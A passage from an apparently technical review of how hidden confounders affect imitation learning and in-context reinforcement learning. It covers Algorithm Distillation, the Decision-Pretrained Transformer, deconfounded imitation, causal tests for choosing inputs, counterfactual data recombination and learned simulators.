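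The last experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. The researchers described the wand task in words, with three objects per scene, and put four complete example games in the prompt. The feature that mattered in these examples was always one of the same two, say colour or shape, while in the test game it was the third feature. To choose the examples, the researchers drew ten possible prompts for each case and kept the one that worked best on twenty games with the two familiar features.

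When the examples explained each result and included a line of reasoning before the final choice, Chinchilla wrote its own explanations and reasoning in the test game and usually found the right object. With neither in the examples, it had some success with the familiar features but did not generalise to the new one. Either explanations or reasoning alone helped, but the two together were more reliable. Adding an unexpected fourth object to the last scene lowered the score, but it stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing.

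The choice of examples mattered a lot. In the main version, the demonstrator tested all three features in a fixed order, whatever it found. When it followed the more sensible policy of stopping once it found the right feature, the model performed worse, and drastically worse if texture was the new feature. In that case, because texture came last in the order, no example showed a test of texture or more than one failed test in a row, and the model had trouble continuing a search past the point where its examples had always ended.

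Lampinen and colleagues reject the inference, drawn from Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, that a system trained on fixed data can never get beyond association. They still expect models that also train on their own actions to learn more robust strategies than models trained only offline, and they call confounding a challenge even for human scientists. Their causal graphs were small and had no loops, whereas real-world causes often feed back on each other. The list of possible experiments was short, and the networks had exactly the right inputs and outputs for the task.

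### Copying a learner

The demonstrators in those experiments followed handwritten rules. Reinforcement learning produces suitable records by the thousand, because a program that learns by trial and error starts with no knowledge of its task. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the full training histories of such programs. This is behavioural cloning in which the model predicts each action from the history so far as well as the current observation. The history spans several episodes, or attempts at the task, so it includes failures followed by improvement. To predict the next action, the model has to infer how much the recorded learner has learned so far and how it will improve on its next attempt.

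After training, the network's weights stay fixed. As the model tries a new task, its attempts and rewards accumulate in its input, and its choices improve. This is called in-context reinforcement learning.

The tests require exploration. In Dark Room, the model must find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid. It receives its own position but no hint of the goal's location until it reaches it. In Dark Key-to-Door, the model must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze that the model receives as images.

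The most informative comparison is between the model trained on learning histories and one that Laskin and colleagues call Expert Distillation. Both had the same network and long memory, but Expert Distillation was trained only on the behaviour of finished experts. The model trained on learning histories improved by trial and error in every environment. It matched a method trained online for a billion steps in the grid tasks and came within 13% of that method's performance in Watermaze. Expert Distillation's performance stayed flat or declined in Dark Room, a larger version of Dark Room, and Watermaze.

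The same happened in a gambling task with ten arms. Rewards lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The model trained on learning histories did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it had learned how to find the good arm, not just where good arms tended to be in training.

Laskin and colleagues attribute the expert-trained model's failure to distribution shift. On their account, the model did not learn to explore because its training data contained no exploration. Self-delusion would predict the same failure. An expert goes straight to the goal, so each of its steps is evidence of where the goal is. A model that treats its own steps as the same kind of evidence will follow its first guess. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be right.

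Strictly speaking, these learning histories violate the condition. In the grid tasks, the source algorithm ran a hundred copies in parallel and pooled what they learned, but the model saw only one copy's history at a time. Part of each copy's improvement therefore came from discoveries missing from its history. In another test, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of a single learner. The model did well in both cases and needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had copied. A likely reason is that reaching the goal gives a clear reward, so the observations soon outweigh any misleading evidence from the actions. The model can evidently tolerate small violations of the condition when feedback is this clear.

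The length of the model's input matters for a related reason. Anything the recorded learner found out before that input begins is hidden from the model. In-context learning first appeared when the input covered about one episode, and it became nearly optimal with two to four. The number of training tasks mattered too. Models trained on 18 or fewer of the 6,561 key-and-door tasks learned nothing on new tasks, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

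Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation, since several of them must fit into the input at once. Later work addresses this. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses a type of network designed for long inputs and examines how far the histories can be thinned out. In-context learning becomes unstable if the gaps are too large, while very small gaps require a lot of computing power and can even slow learning. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) also aims at long histories, because decisions suffer when a model loses information from far back.

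*Vintix* (2025) extends the method to a single model trained on tasks from several domains. The model corrects itself as it acts until it matches the demonstrators on its training tasks. The evidence that it adapts to altered versions of those tasks is preliminary, so training on several domains has not yet enabled it to master new tasks. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), treats the mix of training histories as the critical design choice for such systems, especially when the task or the rewards can change while the model is acting.

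### Ignorant actions, expert answers

An expert's knowledge does harm when the model takes the expert's actions as evidence about the task. It does no harm in the answers that the model has to predict. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer takes four steps to make:

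1. Draw a task τ at random, such as a set of slot machines with particular payout rates.
2. Record a series of actions and results in that task. The actions may be random.
3. Pick a situation in which the model will have to act.
4. Label it with the best action for that situation, which someone who knows τ can work out.

The model takes the recorded series and the situation as input and learns to predict the label. In use, it starts with an empty record, draws an action from its prediction, adds the result to the record and repeats. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes this method and Algorithm Distillation in one framework, which distinguishes the algorithm that produces the recorded actions from the one that supplies the labels.

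The method resembles the counterfactual teaching of Ortega and colleagues, but it uses somebody else's uninformed actions in place of the model's own, so everything can be prepared in advance.

Lee and colleagues call a dataset compliant if each recorded action is independent of the task τ, given the current situation and the record so far. They prove that a model which perfectly fits compliant training data behaves exactly like posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the model as doing this implicitly, drawing a whole task rather than a best machine, as the gambler did. For tasks with several steps per episode, the proof requires a slightly different training procedure, in which the model also sees the best actions for a series of other situations.

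The heart of the proof is the cancellation from the start of this section. For a record D of situations s, actions a, rewards r and next situations s′,

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × Π P(r, s′ | s, a, τ) × P(a | s, earlier record)

where Π means multiplying over all recorded steps. Compliance is what allows the last factor to appear without τ. It is then the same for every task and drops out, leaving the beliefs that a correct experimenter would hold.

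A second result is that all compliant sources of data lead to the same model, provided they can produce the same records, whether the recorded actions come from a random program or a clever learning algorithm. The model's own actions also depend only on the record so far, so in theory it can take the recorded actor's place without being misled. This answers the objection that a recording cannot stand in for a live teacher, but it requires separate answers from somebody who knows the task.

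In tests with five slot machines, the model explored about as well as the standard algorithms designed for the purpose, although nobody had trained it to explore. In a Dark Room of 10 by 10 squares, it received records of random wandering that had earned an average reward of 1.1, then earned 61.5 on goals it had never seen in training.

Another version of the room tests this report's question almost directly. The goal was always in the same corner, but the program shuffled which action moved the model in which direction, so the model had to discover what its own actions did. Given 100 random steps in each of 20 new arrangements, it worked out the best policy every time and scored 83, the maximum.

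A model can also outperform the algorithm that made its training records. Lee and colleagues trained a model on records of a version of Thompson sampling playing slot machines. The payouts followed a hidden linear pattern, which the algorithm ignored. The model exploited the pattern and lost much less reward while learning than the algorithm had.

They also deliberately broke the condition by mixing the best action into the recorded series more often than chance would, which requires knowing the task. The resulting model favoured actions with a solid record over uncertain ones. In effect, it had learned that frequent actions are probably good. They tested it on ready-made records that ranged from fully random to fully expert behaviour, and this inference helped when the records were closer to expert behaviour. A model that drew the same inference from its own past actions would repeat them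 for no good reason, as the imitator did in the gambling task.

The method's main drawback is that someone must supply the best actions as labels. Lee and colleagues found that labels from another trained reinforcement learning program worked almost as well, so the labels can come from trial and error. They leave open what their results mean for large language models, whose training data nobody has sorted into uninformed actions and expert labels.

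### How closely trained models follow the theory

The theorem assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks whether real models come close enough to this for the theorem's conclusion to hold. A true posterior sampler has to pass two tests. First, it should act the same way after any two records with the same evidence, such as the same results in a different order. Second, if it simulates its own future actions and rewards, its action probabilities may change within any one simulated future, but their average across simulated futures should equal its current probabilities, because simulated results are not new evidence.

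The original model predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. One is an ordinary sequence model trained to predict the next action and reward in the records of an experimenter, in this case Thompson sampling. They ran the first test on 5,000 tasks for each setting, with records of up to 500 steps.

All three models failed the first test in every setting. The two variants failed the second test in nearly every setting, and the sequence model passed it in only two. The researchers redesigned the network so that the order of the record could not matter, but the models still changed their behaviour when they altered individual rewards but kept each machine's total the same. The redesigned variant still failed the second test.

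These tests use so many samples that they can detect very small deviations, so a model can fail them and still play well. On slot machines with normally distributed rewards, the sequence model lost almost exactly as much reward while learning as Thompson sampling did. The theorem therefore predicts the quality of such a model's choices fairly well, but its "beliefs" poorly. The failures show that training only approximates the ideal, even when the records satisfy the condition, and are not evidence of self-delusion.

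The need for expert answers may also be avoidable. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train a transformer on rewards instead. For each recorded step, the model estimates Q(h, a), the total reward it can still expect if it takes action a after history h. Training moves this estimate towards

r + max Q(h′, a′)

which is the reward that followed plus the value of the best next action a′, as the model currently estimates it, after the longer history h′. The recorded action no longer serves as an example to copy, so it need not be a good one. On random data, this did much better than predicting the recorded actions.

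The records still have to contain the relevant actions. The method's guarantee weakens as the records cover those actions more thinly, regardless of how good the recorded behaviour was. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the model overrates actions that the data do not support. Even with a large collection of records, the model still has to experiment. Lin and colleagues give the example of two tasks that look identical but reward opposite actions. The rewards from the model's current attempt can show which task it is in, which pooled records from both tasks cannot do.

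Their mathematics also assumes the section's condition, because it defines a policy as a rule that chooses actions from only the history and the current situation. If the people or programs that produced the records had known more, the rewards that followed an action would partly reflect that knowledge, and the model would overestimate the reward it could get by taking the same action.

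## The case for inferring the expert's hidden knowledge from fixed data

A long record can reveal what the experts who made it knew, even if the model can't observe that knowledge directly. Someone who watches a gambler play five slot machines a thousand times can tell which machine the gambler prefers, and can also count how often each one pays out. In *Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used this idea to prove that, under strong assumptions, the expert's records alone determine the interventional policy, which updates its beliefs from the effects of its past actions and not from the fact that it chose them. In the gambling task, this is the policy that kept trying different machines and came to favour the best one.

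### Treating each record as an experiment

A hidden confounder misleads because it varies with the expert's actions. If we pool the records of many gamblers, most pulls of any arm come from gamblers who knew it was the best, so every arm looks good. Within one gambler's record, though, the best arm never changes, so we can compare the arms fairly.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The hidden variable keeps the same value throughout a trajectory.
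- Given that value, the next observation depends only on the current situation and action, and the expert's choice depends only on the current situation.
- Every combination of situation and action occurs infinitely often in every trajectory.

The right policy then follows in three steps:

1. For each record i, count how often each action a in situation s led to each next situation s′. This gives the dynamics, P_i(s′ | s, a). Also count how often the expert chose each action, which gives the expert's policy in that record, π_i(a | s).
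2. When the learner acts, give each record a weight w_i, the probability that its dynamics would have produced the results the learner has seen. This is the product of P_i(s′ | s, a) over all the learner's steps so far.
3. Draw the next action from the weighted average of the recorded policies, Σ w_i π_i(a | s) / Σ w_i.

The calculation uses the expert's policy only in the last step. If we also multiplied each weight by π_i(a | s) for every action the learner has taken, we would get ordinary behavioural cloning.

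The five-armed bandit suits this method because its expert is noisy. In a record of a thousand pulls, the expert pulls the best arm about 600 times and gets about 450 payouts. It pulls each of the other arms about 100 times and gets about 25 payouts from each. A single record therefore shows how often each arm pays out and how the expert plays when that record's best arm is the best.

Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, then pulls arm 1 and gets a payout. The weights are:

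| Best arm in the record | Weight from the results | Share of total weight | Share if the learner's pulls also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 9/19 | 18/23 |
| Arm 3 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 1/19 | 2/23 |
| Arm 2, 4 or 5 (each) | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 3/19 | 1/23 |

With the correct weights, the learner next pulls arm 1 with probability 0.34, arm 3 with 0.13, and each untried arm with 0.18. The last column shows the probabilities a cloned model assigns. It assigns too much to arm 1, and more to arm 3, which has just failed, than to any of the three untried arms.

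None of this contradicts the proof that different games can produce the same expert records, because that proof assumed nothing about how the records came about. Vuorio and colleagues accept that the effects normally can't be determined without observing the hidden variable, but their assumptions supply the missing information.

### Where the records run out

The method fails in the prize-and-frog example. Each record has a single move, so it contains no comparison between the boxes. Longer records would not help by themselves. If the expert opened the same boxes a thousand times, it would find a thousand prizes in box 1 and never open box 2. The record would look the same if both boxes held prizes and the expert had a favourite. But if the expert opened the wrong box by mistake one time in ten, the record would contain about a hundred frogs from box 2, and the method would work.

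The hidden variable must also stay fixed. If the best of the five arms changed at random before every pull and the expert always knew the new one, a single record would be as misleading as many pooled records. Each arm would pay out on 55% of the expert's pulls but only 35% of an uninformed player's pulls.

The interventional policy eventually matches the expert only if the hidden variable influences what the learner observes. Two drivers may take different turns because they have different destinations, but the car responds to the wheel the same way for both, so a learner could not discover its destination by steering and watching what happens. Vuorio and colleagues exclude such cases, where the learner generally needs some demonstrations of the particular task at the time of use.

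Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. The fastest way to identify the hidden variable may involve actions that no expert demonstrated. A wrong guess can also do permanent damage. For example, a robot that pushes an object out of its reach cannot recover by imitating an expert who never did so. Vuorio and colleagues suggest letting the learner try the task several times, with a reset after each attempt.

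Related work shows that records can be sorted by their hidden variable without being infinitely long. In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) assume a known number of hidden values, each with its own dynamics and possibly its own recorded policy. Their algorithm estimates the dynamics in each record, groups records with similar estimates, and then fits one model to all the records in each group.

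One algorithm for sorting records by their hidden value provably recovers every label from roughly K²S records of length K^(3/2) × t, where K is the number of possible hidden values, S is the number of situations, and t is the time a record takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. These figures leave out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. In a small grid world with two hidden values, the algorithm sorted 96.6% of records correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for a standard method started at random.

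Instead of infinite repetition, Kausik and colleagues require that any two hidden values differ in the effect of at least one action in one situation, and that records of both kinds include that action in that situation reasonably often. The bandit meets this requirement because the expert pulls every arm at least 10% of the time. The prize and the frog do not, because no box appears in both kinds of record. Even after sorting the records by hidden value, the learner still needs records of an action taken under a given value to predict what that action does under that value.

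### A right answer that cloning misses

Naive cloning can fail even when the data are sufficient to determine the right policy. Long records of the expert playing the bandit contain all the information required for the three steps, yet a cloned model still treats its own pulls as evidence of what the expert knows. In this case the failure comes from the training objective and from how the predictions are used, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

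Vuorio and colleagues tested this with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, in games of 100 pulls. They drew new expert records for every training update, so memorising a small dataset could not explain a failure. The network learned to predict the expert almost perfectly, but when it chose the arms itself, it matched the deluded policy that the formulas predict and did not converge to the expert's behaviour during the game.

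A test on more expert records would not have revealed the fault. On such records, the naive model settled on the best arm faster than the model that treated its actions correctly, because the expert's pulls show which arm is best. Tagor and colleagues found something similar with their simulated robots, whose compass readings depended on a hidden wind. Methods that relied on the compass did about as well as methods that ignored it, and sometimes better, as long as the wind followed the pattern in the demonstrations. The difference appeared only when the wind changed.

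How well naive cloning works depends on whether the evidence comes mostly from the expert's choices or from the payouts. Vuorio and colleagues varied the noise in both. The interventional policy did about as well as the expert at every noise level, but the cloned policy did so only when the expert was noisier than the payouts, so that most of the evidence came from the payouts. This somewhat limits the practical value of the offline theorem, because a noisy expert leaves more informative records but also makes naive cloning less harmful. In the five-armed bandit, the expert is noisy enough for the theorem to apply but still predictable enough to mislead a clone.

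### Exploring without an expert

The method that Vuorio and colleagues tested most needs no further help from the expert, but the learner must be able to act in the environment during training, so the method is not purely offline. It has three parts.

First, a program explores. It may act at random, provided its actions don't depend on the hidden variable. A neural network, the inference model, reads the exploration so far and summarises it in a code z. A second network uses z to predict the next observation. Training maximises

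log P(s′ | s, a, z) − β × D

where D measures how far the network's belief about z has moved from its starting belief, and β sets how much that counts. The first term favours codes that help to predict what happens next, and the second discourages the network from storing anything else. Since the explorer's choices carry no information about the hidden variable, the inference model learns to rely on their results.

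Second, the inference model estimates z from each of the expert's records. Its estimates remain valid because the environment responds to an action the same way no matter who takes it. A policy network then learns by behavioural cloning to predict the expert's action from the current situation and z.

Third, the trained agent acts by Thompson sampling, drawing a value of z from its current belief at each step.

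Vuorio and colleagues prove that exploration data and expert records together determine the interventional policy under weaker conditions than records alone. The explorer has to cover every situation and action, but the expert no longer does. The expert's records must still let someone who knows the dynamics infer the hidden variable. If the recorded drivers had stayed on roads where ice makes no difference, nobody could tell from their trajectories which of them had driven in icy weather. When these conditions don't hold, Vuorio and colleagues ask the expert during training instead.

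In the bandit, the method closely matched the interventional policy, both on the expert's records and when it chose the arms itself. It needed exploration data and more training than naive cloning.

The final version of the paper, which Vuorio and colleagues published in 2024, concludes from theory and experiment that the method removes the confounding. For this version, they added three simulated control tasks:

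- In LunarLander, the hidden variable decides whether the controls for the spacecraft's left and right engines are swapped. The simulator also replaces 15% of all actions with random ones.
- In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner has to reach a hidden target speed. The learner sees only whether it is too fast or too slow, and 20% of the time this signal is random.
- In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run to a hidden goal. The expert knows where the goal is, while the learner gets a noisy reading of its distance and direction.

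Vuorio and colleagues compared their method with naive cloning and with two methods that also let the learner act during training. In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action for situations the learner reaches. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner earns reward when that network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The researchers had to collect four times as many episodes between updates to get GAIL to work at all.

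A performance gap between a cloned model and one that trains on its own actions is not enough to show self-delusion. Earlier researchers had reported that DAgger beat naive cloning on a version of the HalfCheetah task without random signals. Vuorio and colleagues found no difference on that version, and suggest that the earlier clone may have had too little training data. They added the random signals to make sure that the task tested for confounding.

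### The version that never explores

An appendix to the same paper describes a method that doesn't require exploration. An inference model takes complete expert records, including the actions, and produces a code for each record. Two other networks use the code to predict the observations and the expert's actions. Treating the actions as evidence about the hidden variable is correct at this stage, because the expert knew that variable.

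This inference model would give a learner wrong inferences from its own history, so Vuorio and colleagues train a second one. They use the network that predicts observations as a simulator and generate trajectories from a player who doesn't know the code. The second model is trained on these trajectories, in which the player's actions reveal nothing about the code. The agent uses this second model when it acts.

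Vuorio and colleagues give the full algorithm but report no experiment with it, and they expect it to be harder to train in practice. One likely difficulty is that the simulator has to predict the results of actions the expert seldom took, with no new data to correct its errors. The experiments with exploration therefore show only that separating the expert's knowledge from the learner's own actions works when the learner can collect data to do it. They do not show that a network can find the right policy from fixed data.

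### Choosing which information to copy

In some tasks, the learner can match the expert without inferring what the expert knew, because its own observations are enough. Kumor and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to car horns. A self-driving car imitating this driver has no microphone, but the horns depend on the cars in front, behind and to the side. If its cameras show all of those cars, it can learn how the driver's actions depend on them and match the driver without hearing the horns. Without the side camera, it fails for the same reason as the imitator that learned from drone footage.

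When there are several decisions, the learner may have to ignore its own earlier actions. In a simple case that fits one of Kumor and colleagues' diagrams, an expert knows a hidden number, 0 or 1, and plays it as a first move. A screen then shows the number. The expert's second move repeats the first and earns a reward if it matches the screen.

In every record, the expert's first move, the screen and the expert's second move agree. A clone could therefore learn either to repeat its own first move or to copy the screen, since both rules fit the records perfectly. But the clone's first move is a guess, so repeating it wins only half the time, while copying the screen always wins. A causal diagram can show which rule is right, because in it the screen depends on the hidden number and the clone's first move does not.

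Kumor and colleagues' test finds such rules by working backwards from the last decision. For each action, it replaces the expert's later choices with the learner's rules. The action passes if it meets Zhang and colleagues' test for a single decision or no longer affects the reward. The clone's first move passes for the second reason. If the screen lit up only after the second move, the test would fail, and the clone could do no better than guess.

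The test was checked on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of several diagrams. In one diagram, a later action can make up for an unavoidable mistake in an earlier one. There, the average reward of a clone that used the variables chosen by the test differed from the expert's by 0.04%, compared with 0.26% for a clone that used everything it could see. Both gaps are small because they are averages over random models, many of which presumably had only weak confounding.

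*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the test as the "imitation backdoor condition" and distinguishes it from the standard condition for working out the effects of a series of actions. In one of Kumor and colleagues' examples, the standard condition holds, but an imitator can earn the reward at most half the time, while the expert earns it every time.

The test requires someone to supply the causal diagram, and it doesn't use anything else that might be learned from the data. Vuorio and colleagues' tasks fail the test because the hidden variable affects both the expert's action and what happens next. Their method can still succeed in those tasks because it adds assumptions about how the hidden variable behaves over time.

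The diagram for a task with a thousand steps is too large to search. Tagor and colleagues get around this by assuming that hidden influences reach back only k steps and that the same causal structure repeats throughout. They prove that one can then run the test on a short stretch and reuse the answer. In their large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps of history worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

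### Hidden variables that change

Recent work drops the assumption that the hidden variable stays fixed, but has to replace it with others. In Shao and colleagues' airline task, the season shifts roughly every 30 steps. The older history that their method uses to cancel the noise in the prices serves as an instrument, a variable that helps to predict the current situation but has no connection to the current noise. They prove that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

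T² × (cεν + 2δ)

T is the number of steps, ε is the learning error, c describes the noise, and ν grows as the instrument weakens. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. Even with perfect learning, the bound allows a shortfall of 2δT². Shao and colleagues measure δ on the expert's own histories, which can reveal more of that knowledge than the learner's histories do.

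The method requires the number of steps the noise lasts, or at least an upper limit, and this number generally cannot be confirmed from the data. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the instrument weakened and performance fell as the noise lasted longer. When it lasted 20 steps, the method did little better in the airline task than one that ignored the season. Shao and colleagues consider their assumptions unsuitable for much of healthcare, where noise does not simply add to the intended action.

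In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) allow a hidden variable to influence actions several steps later and provide a test for finding a valid instrument. They then learn the policy either with a simulator or fully offline.

Another approach uses noisy measurements of the hidden variable. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a driver who judges the road's grip from how the car has been handling, while the records contain only rough clues such as wheel slip. Their method is fully offline and lets the grip change during a trip, including in response to the driver's actions. It assumes that the clues are independent of the car's recorded motion once the grip is known, and it needs further conditions to guarantee a unique answer.

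Bo and Ghassami recover a less ambitious policy than Vuorio and colleagues do. Suppose 60% of roads are icy, and an expert who finds the car going fast brakes on ice but carries on if the road is dry. Because careful drivers seldom go fast on ice, 90% of the recorded moments at high speed might come from dry roads. A clone that sees only its speed would carry on. Bo and Ghassami ask what the expert would most often do if something external had set the speed regardless of the road. The expert would usually brake, because most roads are icy.

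The policy does not use the car's speed as evidence about the ice. It also keeps working if the sensors change, and in tests on partly simulated patient data it performed better than cloning under changed conditions. But it does not determine whether the road is icy on a particular trip, so it would brake on dry roads too.

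## The case for generating the missing experience from fixed data

Any fixed record leaves out most of what could have happened. Some researchers try to construct the missing experience from the record, either by recombining pieces of recorded trajectories or by training a simulator on the record and letting a policy practise inside it. Both methods can prepare a model for situations that no expert demonstrated, but they do much less to make up for information that the expert had and the record omits.

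### Recombining recorded scenes

In billiards any ball can hit any other, but at most moments each ball is rolling on its own. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses such moments to make new data. While two balls are apart, neither affects how the other rolls, so the method can combine the first ball's movement from one game with the second ball's from another to create a moment that could have happened but didn't occur in either game.

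Their method, CoDA, works on single steps of a trajectory. Each step consists of a situation s, an action a and the next situation s′, and each situation must come already divided into objects. The program then does the following:

1. Take two recorded steps.
2. For each one, work out which objects and actions influence which objects during that step.
3. Split each step into groups that do not influence each other.
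4. Choose a group that is separate in both steps, and copy its part of s, a and s′ from the second step into the first.
5. Check the new combination. Keep it if the group is still separate, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose a robot has two arms on one rail. Each arm moves at most 10 cm per step, so arms that start more than 20 cm apart cannot collide. The record contains three steps, with positions in centimetres:

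| Record | Left arm | Right arm | Distance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 → 30 | 80 → 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 → 45 | 65 → 60 | 25 |
| 3 | 55 → 60 | 95 → 90 | 40 |

Three records give nine ways to pair a left arm with a right arm, and three of these are the original records. In five of the other six, the arms start more than 20 cm apart, so these pairings are valid new data. The program rejects the sixth, which pairs the left arm of record 3 with the right arm of record 2, because the arms would start 10 cm apart and might collide, and no record shows what happens in a collision. In general, n records with m separate groups allow up to n^m combinations.

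Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of the video game Pong, whose only objects are two paddles and a ball. With 25,000 recorded steps, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the recorded data alone succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 44% when they added an equal amount of recombined data. With 250,000 steps, the figures were 78% and 85%. Overall, recombination helped about as much as doubling the real data.

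A neural network trained to predict the next situation was also used to identify which objects influence which. In a separate test with bouncing objects, recombining data with the help of such a network sped up learning, but using the same network to generate new data directly worked poorly. A network can evidently identify which objects interact even when it can't predict their movements well enough.

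### Combinations that nobody demonstrated

Recombination is most useful when unrelated things always appear together in the demonstrations. For example, if a kitchen robot's demonstrator always opens the microwave before sliding open a cabinet, a model that copies the demonstrator may fail to open the cabinet when the microwave is shut.

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, address this by measuring only what the robot's own action influences. For object j in situation s, they compute

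C_j(s) = average over actions a of D( P(s′_j | s, a) ‖ P(s′_j | s) )

where D measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first distribution is a network's prediction of the object's next state given a particular action, and the second is the same prediction averaged over actions. If the action makes no difference to the object, the two are equal and C_j(s) is zero. The program treats every object below a small threshold as outside the robot's control, and replaces it with the same object from another record in which it was also outside the robot's control. This relies on objects seldom influencing each other directly, which is reasonable for kettles and cabinets but not for billiard balls.

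In one test, the cabinet was open in every demonstration of opening the microwave and closed in every demonstration of moving the kettle. The robot then had to open the microwave with the cabinet closed. With the recombined data, it did this as reliably as it moved the kettle. It failed without extra data. With CoDA, it succeeded about 20% of the time, because CoDA's network misjudged what influenced what.

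In a harder test, the other objects in the kitchen started in random states. The robot moved the kettle in 81% of attempts, compared with 7% without extra data, and opened the microwave in 75%, compared with 1%. But it managed the burner and the sliding cabinet only about 14% of the time, the light switch 1% of the time, and the hinged cabinet never. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suspect that no demonstration contained the arm movements needed to do these tasks from the starting position. Recombination can only put recorded movements into new scenes, so it could not have supplied these movements if they were missing.

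In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) replace the copied pieces with predictions. Their program first generates combinations of situations and actions in which the immediate causes of each object's behaviour look familiar, even if the scene as a whole is new. A network then predicts what happens to each object next, using only the things that influence that object, and a reinforcement learning program trains on the results. Unlike CoDA, MoCoDA works when two objects share a cause and lets researchers choose which combinations to produce.

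They also calculated how much data such a network needs. Let |S| be the number of possible situations and |A| the number of actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a network that treats the scene as a whole needs a number of samples proportional to

|S|² × |A|

while one that treats it as k separate parts needs

k² × (|S|² × |A|)^(1/k)

if the same division into parts holds everywhere. If the first number is a trillion, the second is only 90,000 for three parts.

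In their hardest test, a simulated robot had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table with a hook. Every record showed it sweeping just one box. Two standard offline learning methods succeeded 1% and 2% of the time when trained on the records alone, but 84% and 65% when trained with generated data that covered the possible box positions evenly. With a network that ignored the division into objects, they reached only 26% and 15%. The researchers had to supply that division and specify which objects influence each other in which situations.

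### Why recombination leaves the expert's secret in place

In the box game with one prize and one frog, the action affects what the player finds, so the two belong to one group and stay together in any recombination. If the expert played at two tables at once, the program could pair any choice at the first table with any choice at the second, but every opened box would still contain a prize and never a frog.

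The proof about the one-prize and two-prize games applies here too. Both games produce the same records, so any program that works from the records alone generates the same new data for both.

The methods assume there are no hidden confounders. Armengol Urpí and colleagues explicitly assume no unobserved variables, and CoDA requires the random influences on different objects to be independent. If these assumptions are false, recombination can preserve an error or create a new one.

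Suppose that drivers pull over when they hear a siren, but the record contains only video. An ambulance usually comes into view just afterwards. The measure C would be high for the ambulance, as if pulling over had made it appear, and the program would keep pulling over and the ambulance together in all its new data.

A program can also miss that one part of a scene affects another. In an example from Pitis and colleagues, one of two rooms has an icy floor. The floor never changes within a room, so movement there seems not to depend on it, but comparing the two rooms shows that it does. Their proof therefore requires every part to follow the same rules in all the records it comes from. If nobody recorded the ice, a program could place a skidding car next to one with perfect grip on the same road.

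They also list some kinds of independence they expect to hold widely. One is that an agent's actions are independent of facts the agent doesn't know. That is true of a demonstrator who has to learn by experiment, but not of an expert who has looked inside the boxes.

### Simulators that leave out what the agent saw

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what will follow an action, so a policy can practise in it without touching the real environment. The expert's knowledge can carry over into its predictions in the same way, as in the forest example, where the model overestimated how well hugging a bear would turn out. Rezende and colleagues calculated what such a model would learn from 500 randomly generated visitors. The better the visitor had behaved, the more the model overestimated how well actions would turn out.

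Their remedy is to record one more variable, z, that lies between what the agent saw and what it did. One choice is the action the agent intended, before a deliberate bit of randomness sometimes replaced it with another. The effect of an action is then

P(r | do(a)) = Σ P(r | z, a) × P(z)

where r is the reward and the sum runs over the possible intentions. Suppose the visitor always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but occasionally does something random. It intends to hug half the time. A hug earns 1 when the visitor intended it and −0.5 when the visitor intended to run. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is correct.

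The model can also evaluate the plan of always following the intention, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, still less than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the planner stays at home. If the recorded visitor had been bad at telling bears apart, the planner could do the opposite of what the visitor intended.

The recorded variable z can be the agent's intended action, the probabilities it gave to each action, or its whole internal state. What the agent saw must influence its action only through z. The agent must also sometimes act differently from how it intended, or the records would contain no unintended hugs to learn from.

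The correction worked in tests with trained networks. Planners using the uncorrected model went to the forest, and they also scored lower in a simplified version of Pac-Man. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the corrected model generated food in about half of its simulated runs, as it should have, while the uncorrected model generated it too often.

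This works only if the engineers built the recorded agent, because they need to log its intentions and sometimes make it act at random. Human demonstrators leave no such log, so the alternative is to have the simulator predict everything the demonstrator saw. In 2020, Rezende and colleagues considered this often impractical when the agent sees images.

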